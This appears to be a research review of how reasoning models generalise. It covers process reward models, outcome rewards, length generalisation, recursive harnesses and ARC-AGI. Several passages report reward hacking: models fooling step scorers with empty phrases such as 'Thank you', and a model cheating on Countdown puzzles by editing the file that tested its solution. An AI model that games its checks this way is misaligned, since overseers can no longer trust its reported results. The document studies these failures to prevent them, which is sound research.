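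Some of those results probably came from memory. The researchers made the model answer without any working and kept its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. On AIME problems, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer only 6.4% of the time. This is a correlation, though, and details in a problem can also narrow down the plausible answers.

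### How a step scorer works

A process reward model is a neural network that reads a question and a partial solution and scores the latest step. Training one requires examples of good and bad steps, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the two main ways to get them. Human experts can label each step, which is accurate but expensive. Alternatively, a model can continue the solution many times from a given step. The step's label is then the share of continuations that reach the right answer, so if six of eight do, the label is 0.75.

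The second method partly brings back the original problem. After a model cancels the 6s in 16/64, nearly every continuation ends in 1/4, so the bad step gets a high score. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared the scores from two process reward models with human judgements of the reasoning. The scores followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps, and lucky guesses scored about as well as sound solutions.

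In an early study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues found that scorers trained on labels for each step beat scorers trained on labels for whole solutions at every amount of training data. But the scorers were used to pick out good solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained its first large reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a model can exploit these reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of compute. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs DeepSeek's decisions, adds that the company found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. DeepSeek rewarded only the right answer and the right format, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

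### From step scores to a training signal

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this sum for much of the exploitation. They credit step $t$ of an $n$-step solution with the lowest score instead:

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w,\end{cases}$$

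where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the position of the worst step. Suppose a solution has three harmless opening steps, then an error, then a valid step that builds on the error.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the problem | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 2. Describe a plan | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 3. Define the variables | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
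| 4. Make an error | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 5. Continue from the error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the model learns to restate problems and describe plans even when its solution fails. Cheng and colleagues' model learned to write preliminary thoughts without ever solving anything, and training collapsed after 25 updates. When they used the minimum step score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5% before training, 49.3% after training with step scores alone, and 48.3% after training with an outcome reward.

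### How models exploit the scorer

The minimum delayed the exploitation but did not stop it. After about 270 updates, the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer judges each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even when nothing followed them. In another version of the training, the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

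Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems with a step scorer as the only reward. With one scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the score reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no mistakes.

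The researchers then reworded the first model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since the model still got almost every problem wrong. The test was unusually harsh, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters solves very few AIME problems and so had hardly any good solutions to learn from. Still, when the researchers removed the question altogether, one scorer's average scores fell by only 0.07, so it cannot be checking the argument properly.

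When Cheng and colleagues supplied the correct answer for 10% of the training problems and rewarded it, training remained stable and the average rose to 53.3%. This was five points higher than with the outcome reward, but 4.5 of those points came from nine extra problems on one 40-question contest. On two other base models, the lead was 3.8 and 2.7 points. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes another safeguard, used by one method for code, which is to count the step scores only when the final result is right.

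To make scoring easier, Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a marking scheme for each training problem, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to mark solutions from 0 to 10 against it. Training with these marks cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini also classified solutions as sound or unsound. Human experts mostly agreed with its classifications, but one wrong approval among 1,024 attempts can make a problem count as solved. The number of correct answers with harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer.

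### Step scores on unfamiliar problems

Most of this work tests models on the same kind of competition problem they were trained on. For instance, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scorer trained on both step labels and final answers improves reinforcement learning by 2.1% on average over an established scorer. This gain is modest and is not evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation.

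*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) tests a shift from mathematics to logic. The scorers chose the best of eight answers from Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training signal for the scorer | FOLIO | LogiQA 2.0 | LogicNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.9% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Share of successful continuations | 54.2% | 33.4% | 25.4% |
| Mutual information | 59.6% | 37.7% | 32.1% |

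A scorer can therefore pick out better answers outside the subject it was trained on, although on LogicNLI the usual labels were hardly better than random ones. The scorers only chose among finished answers, so the result does not show that a model trained on their scores would reason better about logic.

The best evidence on training comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue's controlled study, in which process rewards improved accuracy on the longest problems. Their problem generator supplied every correct intermediate value, so the model had no learned scorer to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise proposes checking steps with programs instead of neural networks. Such checks seem clearly preferable to learned scorers where they exist, but few steps in ordinary reasoning can be checked this way.

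### Rewarding answers that resemble demonstrations

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine verifiable rewards with human demonstrations. A second model, the discriminator, trains alongside the first and estimates the probability $D$ that an answer is a demonstration and not the model's own work. The reward is

$$R = \text{correct} \times D,$$

where "correct" is 1 if the answer passes the automatic check and 0 otherwise.

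This can discourage cheating when the check is flawed. In one experiment, the model had to solve Countdown puzzles in code but could also edit the file that tested its solution. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them involved cheating. An ideal discriminator compares how common a kind of answer is in the demonstrations and in the model's output. If 90% of the model's answers cheat, a cheating answer gets $D = 0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ and an honest one gets $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.9$. Cheating therefore earns less reward as it becomes more common. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the cheating rate ended at 1%, compared with more than 96% after ordinary RLVR.

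On bug fixing, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as ordinary RLVR did. Models trained with the method made small edits like those of human programmers, whereas models trained with ordinary RLVR tended to rewrite the whole program.

These results provide little evidence about reasoning. The discriminator received the finished code but not the chain of thought, so it rewarded the form of the answer, not the steps behind it. The test problems were new but came from the same sources as the training problems, and the main experiments report no out-of-distribution accuracy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) also warns that every added reward term gives a model something else to exploit. For example, when the discriminator read whole stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely during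 training.

### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

Pang and Wang keep the outcome reward and change the training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their task of finding inputs that produce a given output, using 50,000 problems built from 18 functions. Each function gives the same output for several inputs. They tested the model on functions not used in training.

One test function takes a string of digits and replaces the first with the remainder when the sum of the first and last digits is divided by 5. It then replaces each middle digit with its own remainder after division by 5 and drops the last digit. For an input that produces 424, the first and last digits can be 1 and 3, the second must be 2 or 7, and the third must be 4 or 9. This gives 1243 without guessing. Trying whole strings would also work fairly soon, because 80 of the 10,000 four-digit strings are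 solutions, but for a nine-digit output only about one string in two million is a solution.

On new functions with outputs of four to six digits, the model reached about 90% accuracy and derived its answers in 85% of cases. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder in four ways. When the model had to give three to six solutions instead of two, accuracy stayed above 80%. The model derived its answers less than half of the time in each of the other three settings: longer outputs, more solutions combined with longer outputs, and functions that change the length of the string. Otherwise it tried one complete string after another, often until it ran out of tokens. Accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6%.

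They trained a second model on an equal mixture of the original problems and problems with only one solution. A typical new function reverses the digits and adds 1 to each, with 9 becoming 0. If the output is 507, subtracting 1 from each digit gives 496, and reversing that gives 694. These problems look less like the test, which asks for several solutions. Accuracy on the original kind of problem hardly changed, but on the length-changing functions the two models differed greatly in all three runs.

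| Run | Accuracy, original training | Accuracy, mixed training | Derivation, original training | Derivation, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| Repeat 1 | 5.7% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 95.1% |
| Repeat 2 | 4.1% | 18.3% | 50.8% | 93.2% |

Pang and Wang rule out some simpler explanations. Adding more functions with several solutions did not help, so variety alone is not the cause. The new problems were not consistently harder, and the result held with another set of functions. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified the strategies, and its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 solutions.

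However, the change of strategy explains only part of the gain. In the main run, the first model derived its answers 48% of the time and scored 6.0%, so it can't have averaged more than 12.5% on the answers it derived. If the second model had been no better at derivation, deriving 91.6% of its answers would have given it a score of at most 11.5%, but it scored 25.2%. It must therefore have become better at derivation too, at least on the problems where the first model had given up on deriving the answer. This may be because the single-solution functions give practice in undoing additions that wrap around after 9, and all the length-changing functions use similar arithmetic with remainders, so the added problems may be more like the test problems than they look.

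When single-solution problems made up three-quarters of the mixture, the model derived its answers even more often but was less accurate than with an equal mixture. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few solutions.

On six public mathematics benchmarks, the second model averaged 39.8%, compared with 35.9% for the first and 35.1% before training. Most of its lead over the first model comes from solving seven more problems on three small contests. The main experiments use only one base model. Llama-3.1-8B never learned the task well, and Qwen3-4B had almost mastered it after 20 updates, so it is unclear whether stronger models lose their strategy in the same way.

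### Information per step

Pang and Wang explain the advantage of derivation by how much uncertainty each step removes. If there are $N$ possible answers and $S$ of them are correct, finding a correct one takes

$$D = \log_2\frac{N}{S}$$

bits of information. With a million six-digit strings and one solution, $D$ is 19.9 bits. Deriving one digit leaves 100,000 strings and so removes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and six such steps are enough. Ruling out one complete guess leaves 999,999 strings. That removes $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000/999{,}999)$, or about 1.4 millionths of a bit. If a guess takes 20 tokens, the model's limit of 8,192 tokens allows about 400 guesses, which cover 0.04% of the strings.

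An outcome reward never measures these bits. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which studies guessing on science benchmarks, points out that such a reward does not distinguish an answer found by search from one the model derived. That is true of any two correct attempts, but not of the average over many. Let $p(s)$ be the chance that the current model will eventually succeed from point $s$ in a solution. Pang and Wang show that the expected update credits each token with the change it makes in this chance:

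$$\Delta p_t = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t).$$

Suppose a model chooses derivation in half of its attempts and guesses whole strings in the other half. Derivation succeeds 60% of the time and guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so the model's overall chance of success is 35%. Choosing derivation raises that chance to 60%, for a credit of +0.25, and choosing to guess lowers it to 10%, for a credit of −0.25.

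GRPO scores whole attempts, so it rewards a lucky guess and penalises a derivation with a slip in it. Over many attempts, though, it still shifts the model towards derivation without scoring any steps, because derivations are correct more often. Suppose derivations are correct 60% of the time and guesses 10%, and a correct attempt gets about +1.36 and a wrong one −0.73. Derivations then average $0.6 \times 1.36 - 0.4 \times 0.73 \approx +0.52$, and guesses average −0.52.

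Problems with only one solution widen the gap between guessing and derivation. If 80 of 10,000 strings are correct, 100 random guesses have about a 55% chance of including a correct one. If only one string is correct, the chance is 1%, so guessing is rarely rewarded, while derivation can work as well as before. Pang and Wang tested the idea in two other ways, by cutting the token limit to 5,000 and by adding restrictions on the digits. Both changes made derivation more common, but neither matched the equal mixture in overall accuracy.

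### Where the argument depends on its assumptions

The result about credit is exact for a method that uses the true value of $p(s)$. For GRPO it is an approximation that holds only for large groups of attempts and leaves out clipping. The experiments used groups of 16, so individual updates are noisy. The model must also sometimes try the better strategy for training to reinforce it. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, models that had practised only one strategy never discovered the other.

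A more serious limitation is that $\Delta p_t$ measures whether a step makes a correct answer more likely, not whether the step is valid. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 raises the chance of a correct answer as much as a proper division does. Writing down a memorised answer scores even higher, because it supplies all 19.9 bits at once. An outcome reward therefore reinforces whatever works most reliably on the training problems, which is good reasoning only if shortcuts and recall fail on them.

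The argument also covers only the training problems. Pang and Wang's first model had learned to derive most of its answers to familiar problems, as the theory predicts, but it still abandoned that strategy on harder ones. A simple classifier could predict the first model's strategy from its internal state better than chance before the model had written any reasoning. For the second model, a classifier could do so only after the model had analysed the function. The first model may therefore have been choosing by habit, but the theory does not explain why only some habits carry over to new problems.

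### Scoring steps or choosing problems

Step scores can locate an error and penalise a bad method even when it gives the right answer. In principle, they would catch the cancelled 6s even if that trick worked on every problem in the training set. But the scorer has to stay accurate while the model is learning to exploit it, and learned scorers have so far needed real answers alongside them to prevent collapse.

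Choosing problems on which a bad strategy fails lets a developer keep the exact check of the answer. To catch the cancelled 6s, a developer would add fractions such as 12/24, where cancelling the 2s gives 1/4 instead of 1/2, and no wording of the solution could make 1/4 pass. But the developer has to know which bad strategy to exclude and be able to create such problems, which is easy for fractions and string functions and much harder for an essay or a medical diagnosis. This method also doesn't penalise occasional bad steps that leave the answer correct.

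For mathematics and code, choosing which problems to train on looks like the better approach to try first, because it needs no second model and gave Pang and Wang a more than threefold gain on the largest shift. This comparison is indirect, since none of these experiments tried both approaches on the same shifted problems. After the mixed training, the model still scored only about 25% on that shift, and many of its remaining errors were mistakes in individual steps, which a reliable step check could catch.

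## Training for longer problems than those seen

Pang and Wang's first model had learned to derive its answers, but it often went back to guessing when the outputs became longer. Length generalisation, the ability to solve longer problems than those in training, is difficult for language models even when the method stays the same. This is partly because errors compound over more steps. A model that has added numbers of up to ten digits has also never matched the thirtieth digit of one number with the thirtieth of another, so the signals that mark each token's position are unfamiliar there. Its fixed number of layers also limits how many steps it can work through without writing them down. Writing them down makes the text longer, and models perform worse on long text, as Golikov and colleagues found when they put several problems in one prompt.

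### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models from early that year on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. They reported that the models fail completely once a puzzle is large enough.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks from the first of three pegs to the last, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n-1$ |
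| Checkers Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row that has one empty space | $(n+1)^2-1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Depends on the boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight, which takes 255. Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some puzzle size. Chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near that point, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help.

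The failures were also uneven. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake within the first 50 with twelve. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They conclude that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models scored zero on them. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three.

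Lawsen also blamed limits on output length. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. However, most models failed before nine disks, whose 511 moves need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen later argued instead that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. Lawrence Chan reproduced the experiment in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) and found some support for this. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the list was too long to work out manually, give the correct algorithm, then write a wrong list without reasoning about it. This could also explain why the chains of thought became shorter.

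When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models were highly accurate in a small number of trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a textbook exercise that a model could recall. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later described his reply as a joke full of errors.

A more careful replication supports part of each side. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so output length was not a problem. The model still struggled once there were about eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, two pairs can cross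 and one pair can row back, repeatedly, so a long solution may need only a simple pattern.

The early models therefore had trouble carrying out long procedures, but a sudden collapse does not show that they lacked a general method. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right, with independent errors, would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

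### Newer models on the same puzzles

Stronger models fail at higher levels of difficulty. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles with rising levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro reached a higher level of Checkers Jumping than the other models, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. The researchers interpret the sudden failures as a sign of brittle heuristics, because they expect a real algorithm to degrade gradually. But their own formula for compounding errors predicts a sharp fall, and they counted unfinished or wrongly formatted answers as failures.

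Giving each step of a problem its own model call stops earlier working from interfering with later steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this approach, with voting on each move, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

The approach works less well on Checkers Jumping than on the Tower of Hanoi. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move per call. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step, so voting could correct its mistakes. On Checkers Jumping, models rarely got most moves wrong, but they got a few wrong more than half of the time, and voting on those moves only confirmed the error. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15.

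Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagree, then combine plans that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves each. They ran it at low reasoning effort, so these figures understate what it could do. The hard moves differed between models, which suggests that the difficulty depends more on the model than on the puzzle.

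### Written steps and position encodings

Before 2025, most methods for helping models solve problems longer than those in training changed how a problem was written or how the model represented the positions of tokens. One method wrote numbers backwards, so that 347 + 285 = 632 became 743 + 582 = 236. The model could then produce the units first and carry as it went. Another put matching labels beside digits with the same place value. Researchers also designed new position encodings, which mark where each token is in the sequence, or used no position encodings.

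These changes worked in controlled experiments, but Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* that many are specific to one task and may not suit a general-purpose model. Writing out intermediate steps can be used on more tasks, but it doesn't always help with longer problems. It let Xu and colleagues' model solve twenty-step path problems, but writing out the full working did not help Dziri and colleagues' model multiply larger numbers.

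### Training on the model's own answers

A model trained on sums of up to 16 digits can often add 17-digit numbers, even if it fails at 30. Lee and colleagues used this to extend a model's range one digit at a time. They first trained a transformer with 14 million parameters on two million reversed sums of 1 to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and they trained it further on those answers, mixed with the earlier data. The next round used 18 digits, and so on. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had checked the answers it generated for training. The same method extended copying from strings of 10 digits to strings of more than 120.

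By the end, 100-digit sums were no longer out-of-distribution, because the model had practised them. At each round, it had generalised from one length to the next. Reaching 100 digits took about 84 rounds, or 126,000 training updates, compared with 10,000 for the original sums.

On harder tasks, such as multiplication and maze solving, the model's answers need some filtering before it trains on them. Without filtering, wrong answers became training data for the next round and led to more wrong answers, until training failed. Filtering by length and by majority vote prevented this. Neither filter needs the correct answer, but a majority vote can't remove an error that the model makes consistently, as in Checkers Jumping.

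### Looped models

A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, writes this as

$$h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r),$$

where $h_r$ is the state after $r$ passes and $F_\theta$ is the shared stack of layers. Three layers used 12 times give 36 layers of sequential computation without any extra parameters. A longer problem can have more passes, which addresses the fixed number of layers directly.

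In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025), a looped model was more accurate than an ordinary one on artificial sequences longer than those in training. The test was mild, since neither model's accuracy fell steadily as the sequences grew. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied how looped models handle longer problems. They trained two kinds of three-layer looped model to follow chains of relations, such as Ann's mother's employer's city. The training chains had up to 11 steps, and the models were given only the final answers.

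Both models learned to take one relation after another. One keeps its current result in a fixed place and moves its attention along the relations, while the other passes the result from each position to the next. To check that the second model used these results, the researchers replaced its state partway through 14-step chains with its state from a chain that had the same relations but a different starting point. In 73% of cases, the final answer changed to the one for the other starting point. The model was therefore carrying out the procedure on chains longer than those in its training.

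On much longer chains, the internal signals fade and the models rarely correct an error. More passes can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. By contrast, *Looped World Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which quality improved predictably with more passes. The benefit of extra passes therefore seems to depend on the model and how far it goes beyond its training.

Liang and colleagues also found that models could answer long problems correctly without the expected intermediate results. One of their tasks repeatedly multiplies a number by the next input, adds 1 and takes a remainder. If an input is 0, the result is 1 whatever came before, so a model could skip all the earlier steps. Good accuracy on long problems therefore doesn't prove that a model follows every step. These models are tiny and learned only one task each, so the evidence for general language models is still limited.

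### Training inside a recursive harness

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, avoid giving the model a long input. A harness is the program around a model that supplies its context, tools and calls to other models. Many harnesses put the whole record of a task back into the prompt at every turn, so the prompt grows until it looks unlike anything in training. In a Recursive Language Model (RLM), the input stays in a code environment. The main model, called the root, writes code to inspect parts of the input, and that code can call a language model with a fresh context on any part.

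Suppose the task is to count how many of 2,000 questions ask about a place. The root can write a program that sends a model 50 questions at a time to label, then adds up the labels. If the test has 16,000 questions, the root writes almost the same program, which makes 320 calls instead of 40. The full task is eight times longer than any in training, but every call still contains 50 short questions. Zhang and colleagues call such a task "locally in-distribution", because each call gives the model a familiar input that it can handle.

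They use "in-distribution" loosely, checking whether the model solves the pieces reliably rather than whether similar pieces appeared in its training data. The term is therefore more useful for describing when the method works than for predicting whether it will.

The main experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B on short versions of six tasks and tested it on longer ones. In the RLM, only the root's behaviour was trained.

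| Task | Training length (tokens) | Test length (tokens) | Increase | Can code do most of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32,000–64,000 | 2–4 million | 64× | Yes |
| GraphWalks | Up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 2–8× | Yes |
| LongBenchPro | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8× | Not stated |
| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8× | No |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4× | No |
| Ada-LEval | 8,000 | 128,000 | 16× | No |

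Without a harness, the model often earned more reward on the short training tasks than the RLM did, but much of its improvement did not carry over to the long ones. The RLM learned more slowly, and its reward on long tasks closely followed its reward on short ones. The 64-fold result is less impressive than it sounds, because it came from a task of finding passages in a long text, where a harness that could run code but not call other models also generalised well. On tasks where a model has to judge the pieces, the largest increase was 16-fold.

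The strategy also transferred between subjects. After learning to find texts with similar writing styles, the RLM improved at finding similar mathematics problems. Training on the stances of Twitter posts helped it find errors in transcripts of language models, and training on question types helped it identify spam. In all three cases, the RLM transferred better than the other harnesses and the model alone.

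### Different decompositions and RLM-27B

These transfers worked between tasks that divide into subtasks in the same way. Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained models on eight benchmarks whose tasks must be divided differently, and added training on synthetic tasks designed for those benchmarks.

| Average over eight benchmarks | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
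| In the RLM harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RL on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RL on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| SFT on synthetic solutions (RLM-27B) | – | 58.5 |

RL on the short tasks only returned the weaker model to its score without the harness, and it raised the stronger model's score by just 2.4 points.

To make the synthetic tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate examples from each benchmark and proposed a program that could solve them. It then built easier tasks with different content that the same program would solve. For three benchmarks, prepared answers replaced the calls to other models, which made training cheaper. Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,500 resulting records produced RLM-27B. It averaged 58.5, 26.9% higher than the untrained model's 46.1 in the same harness, and used about half as many tokens. About 70% of the gain came from three of the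 eight benchmarks, while the score on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, rose by only 0.1 points.

A stronger model, not RLM-27B, found a suitable decomposition program for each benchmark and supplied it as a hint while the training records were being made. The result shows that a model can learn a decomposition from easy examples and use it on harder material, but not that it can work out how to split an unfamiliar kind of task.

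### The model or the program around it

The program clearly does part of the generalising. A loop that runs 320 times is as reliable as one that runs 40 times, and no call has to handle a longer input. In the million-step Tower of Hanoi, the researchers also chose to split the task into single moves, so the success is little evidence of whether the model could have found that split itself.

The RLM harness contains no such plan, so the root has to write one, which is hard. Without training, the weaker model did worse in the RLM than alone. A model trained in Pi, a harness similar to common coding agents, learned to read a fixed part of the data or write out long lists manually, which worked on short tasks and failed on long ones. A root that writes a loop for any number of questions is using steps that still work as the problem grows, much like a model that has learned to carry in addition.

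It therefore seems fair to credit the model with choosing a general procedure and the program with carrying it out over many steps. Chan asks why anyone should judge a model without its usual tools, and a developer who wants long tasks done has little reason to. But testing the whole system can't show that the network itself has become better at long reasoning.

The network's own limits still reduce performance when the root has to track several tasks. Zhang and colleagues chained four tasks so that each correct answer unlocked the next. RLM-27B solved the separate tasks 97.5% of the time, so it would complete about 90% of the chains if the tasks were independent, but it completed only 55.2%. Further training taught it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, which raised the completion rate to 77.5%. Suggesting this approach in the prompt without further training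 lowered the rate to 47.2%.

Some tasks cannot be split cleanly into separate parts. A contradiction in a contract may lie between clause 3 and clause 97, and calls that each read one page would miss it. Comparing every pair of 1,000 clauses would take 499,500 calls and would still miss a contradiction that only appears when three clauses are read together. On CTC-Bench, which includes finding contradictions and outliers in long collections, RLM-27B scored 39.8, up from 19.1 before training.

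Even a clean split can produce pieces that are too small. Each move in Checkers Jumping depends only on the current board, but GPT-5.2 got some moves wrong until it could plan several moves ahead. Each piece must be short enough to be familiar to the model but still contain what the model needs to solve it.

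## Results on tasks that no model has seen

Splitting up a long task works because each piece resembles the model's training data. Other tests try to avoid this resemblance by using hidden puzzles, unsolved mathematics or discoveries made after the training data ends. Unlike perturbation tests, they don't start from a known problem whose answer the model may have memorised. The strongest models now do very well on such tasks when success is easy to check, but seem to do worse when success is a matter of judgement.

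### Coloured grids with hidden rules

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, instead of how well it performs skills it has practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grid of each pair might contain closed outlines and the second the same outlines filled with red.

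The rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives three reasons why the design resists memorisation: every puzzle has its own rule, each puzzle has too few examples for statistical pattern-matching, and official scores come from puzzles that developers never see. Version 2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 30 seconds to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for version 2.

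Language models made almost no progress on version 1 of ARC-AGI for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. By November 2026, the best scores on ARC Prize's leaderboard were 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2.

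### Test-time training

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters before anyone uses it. In test-time training, a copy of the model first trains on the examples in the new problem, then answers it. An entry using this method scored 53.5% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI version 1 in the 2024 ARC Prize contest. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

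A typical procedure for one puzzle has four steps:

1. Hold back one example pair and have the model predict its second grid from the other pairs. Three pairs give three such exercises.
2. Rotate and reflect the grids, which turns the three exercises into 24, and swap colours to make more.
3. Train a copy of the model briefly on these exercises.
4. Have the copy answer the real question in several orientations, turn the answers back, and choose the most common one.

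If the example pairs are $(x_i, y_i)$, the copy minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i\sum_g \log p_\theta\big(g(y_i)\mid g(x_i),\ \text{the other pairs changed by } g\big),$$

where $g$ runs over the rotations, reflections and colour swaps. Each change applies to all the pairs at once, so the puzzle still has one consistent rule. "Everything falls to the bottom" may become "everything moves to the left", for example.

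The model learns the rule from the puzzle itself, so it can't have stored the answer. But it may still depend on having practised similar rules. The winners of the 2025 contest combined test-time training with generated puzzles and scored 24% on version 2, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Systems without any pretraining help to separate generalisation from memorisation. CompressARC, which won a 2025 ARC Prize paper award, trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solves about 20–34% of ARC-AGI version 1 and 4% of version 2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the public puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and reached 44% on version 1 and 7% on version 2. A network can therefore learn many of the rules from the puzzles alone. Vakde also points out that every concept in the version 1 evaluation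 puzzles occurs in the training puzzles, so the evaluation tests new combinations of familiar concepts.

### Dense training on similar puzzles

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that frontier models have partly got around the design of ARC-AGI versions 1 and 2. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. If the hidden puzzles come from the same distribution as the public ones, almost every hidden puzzle will resemble some practice puzzle. The model then has little left to work out during the test, even though it has never seen the test.

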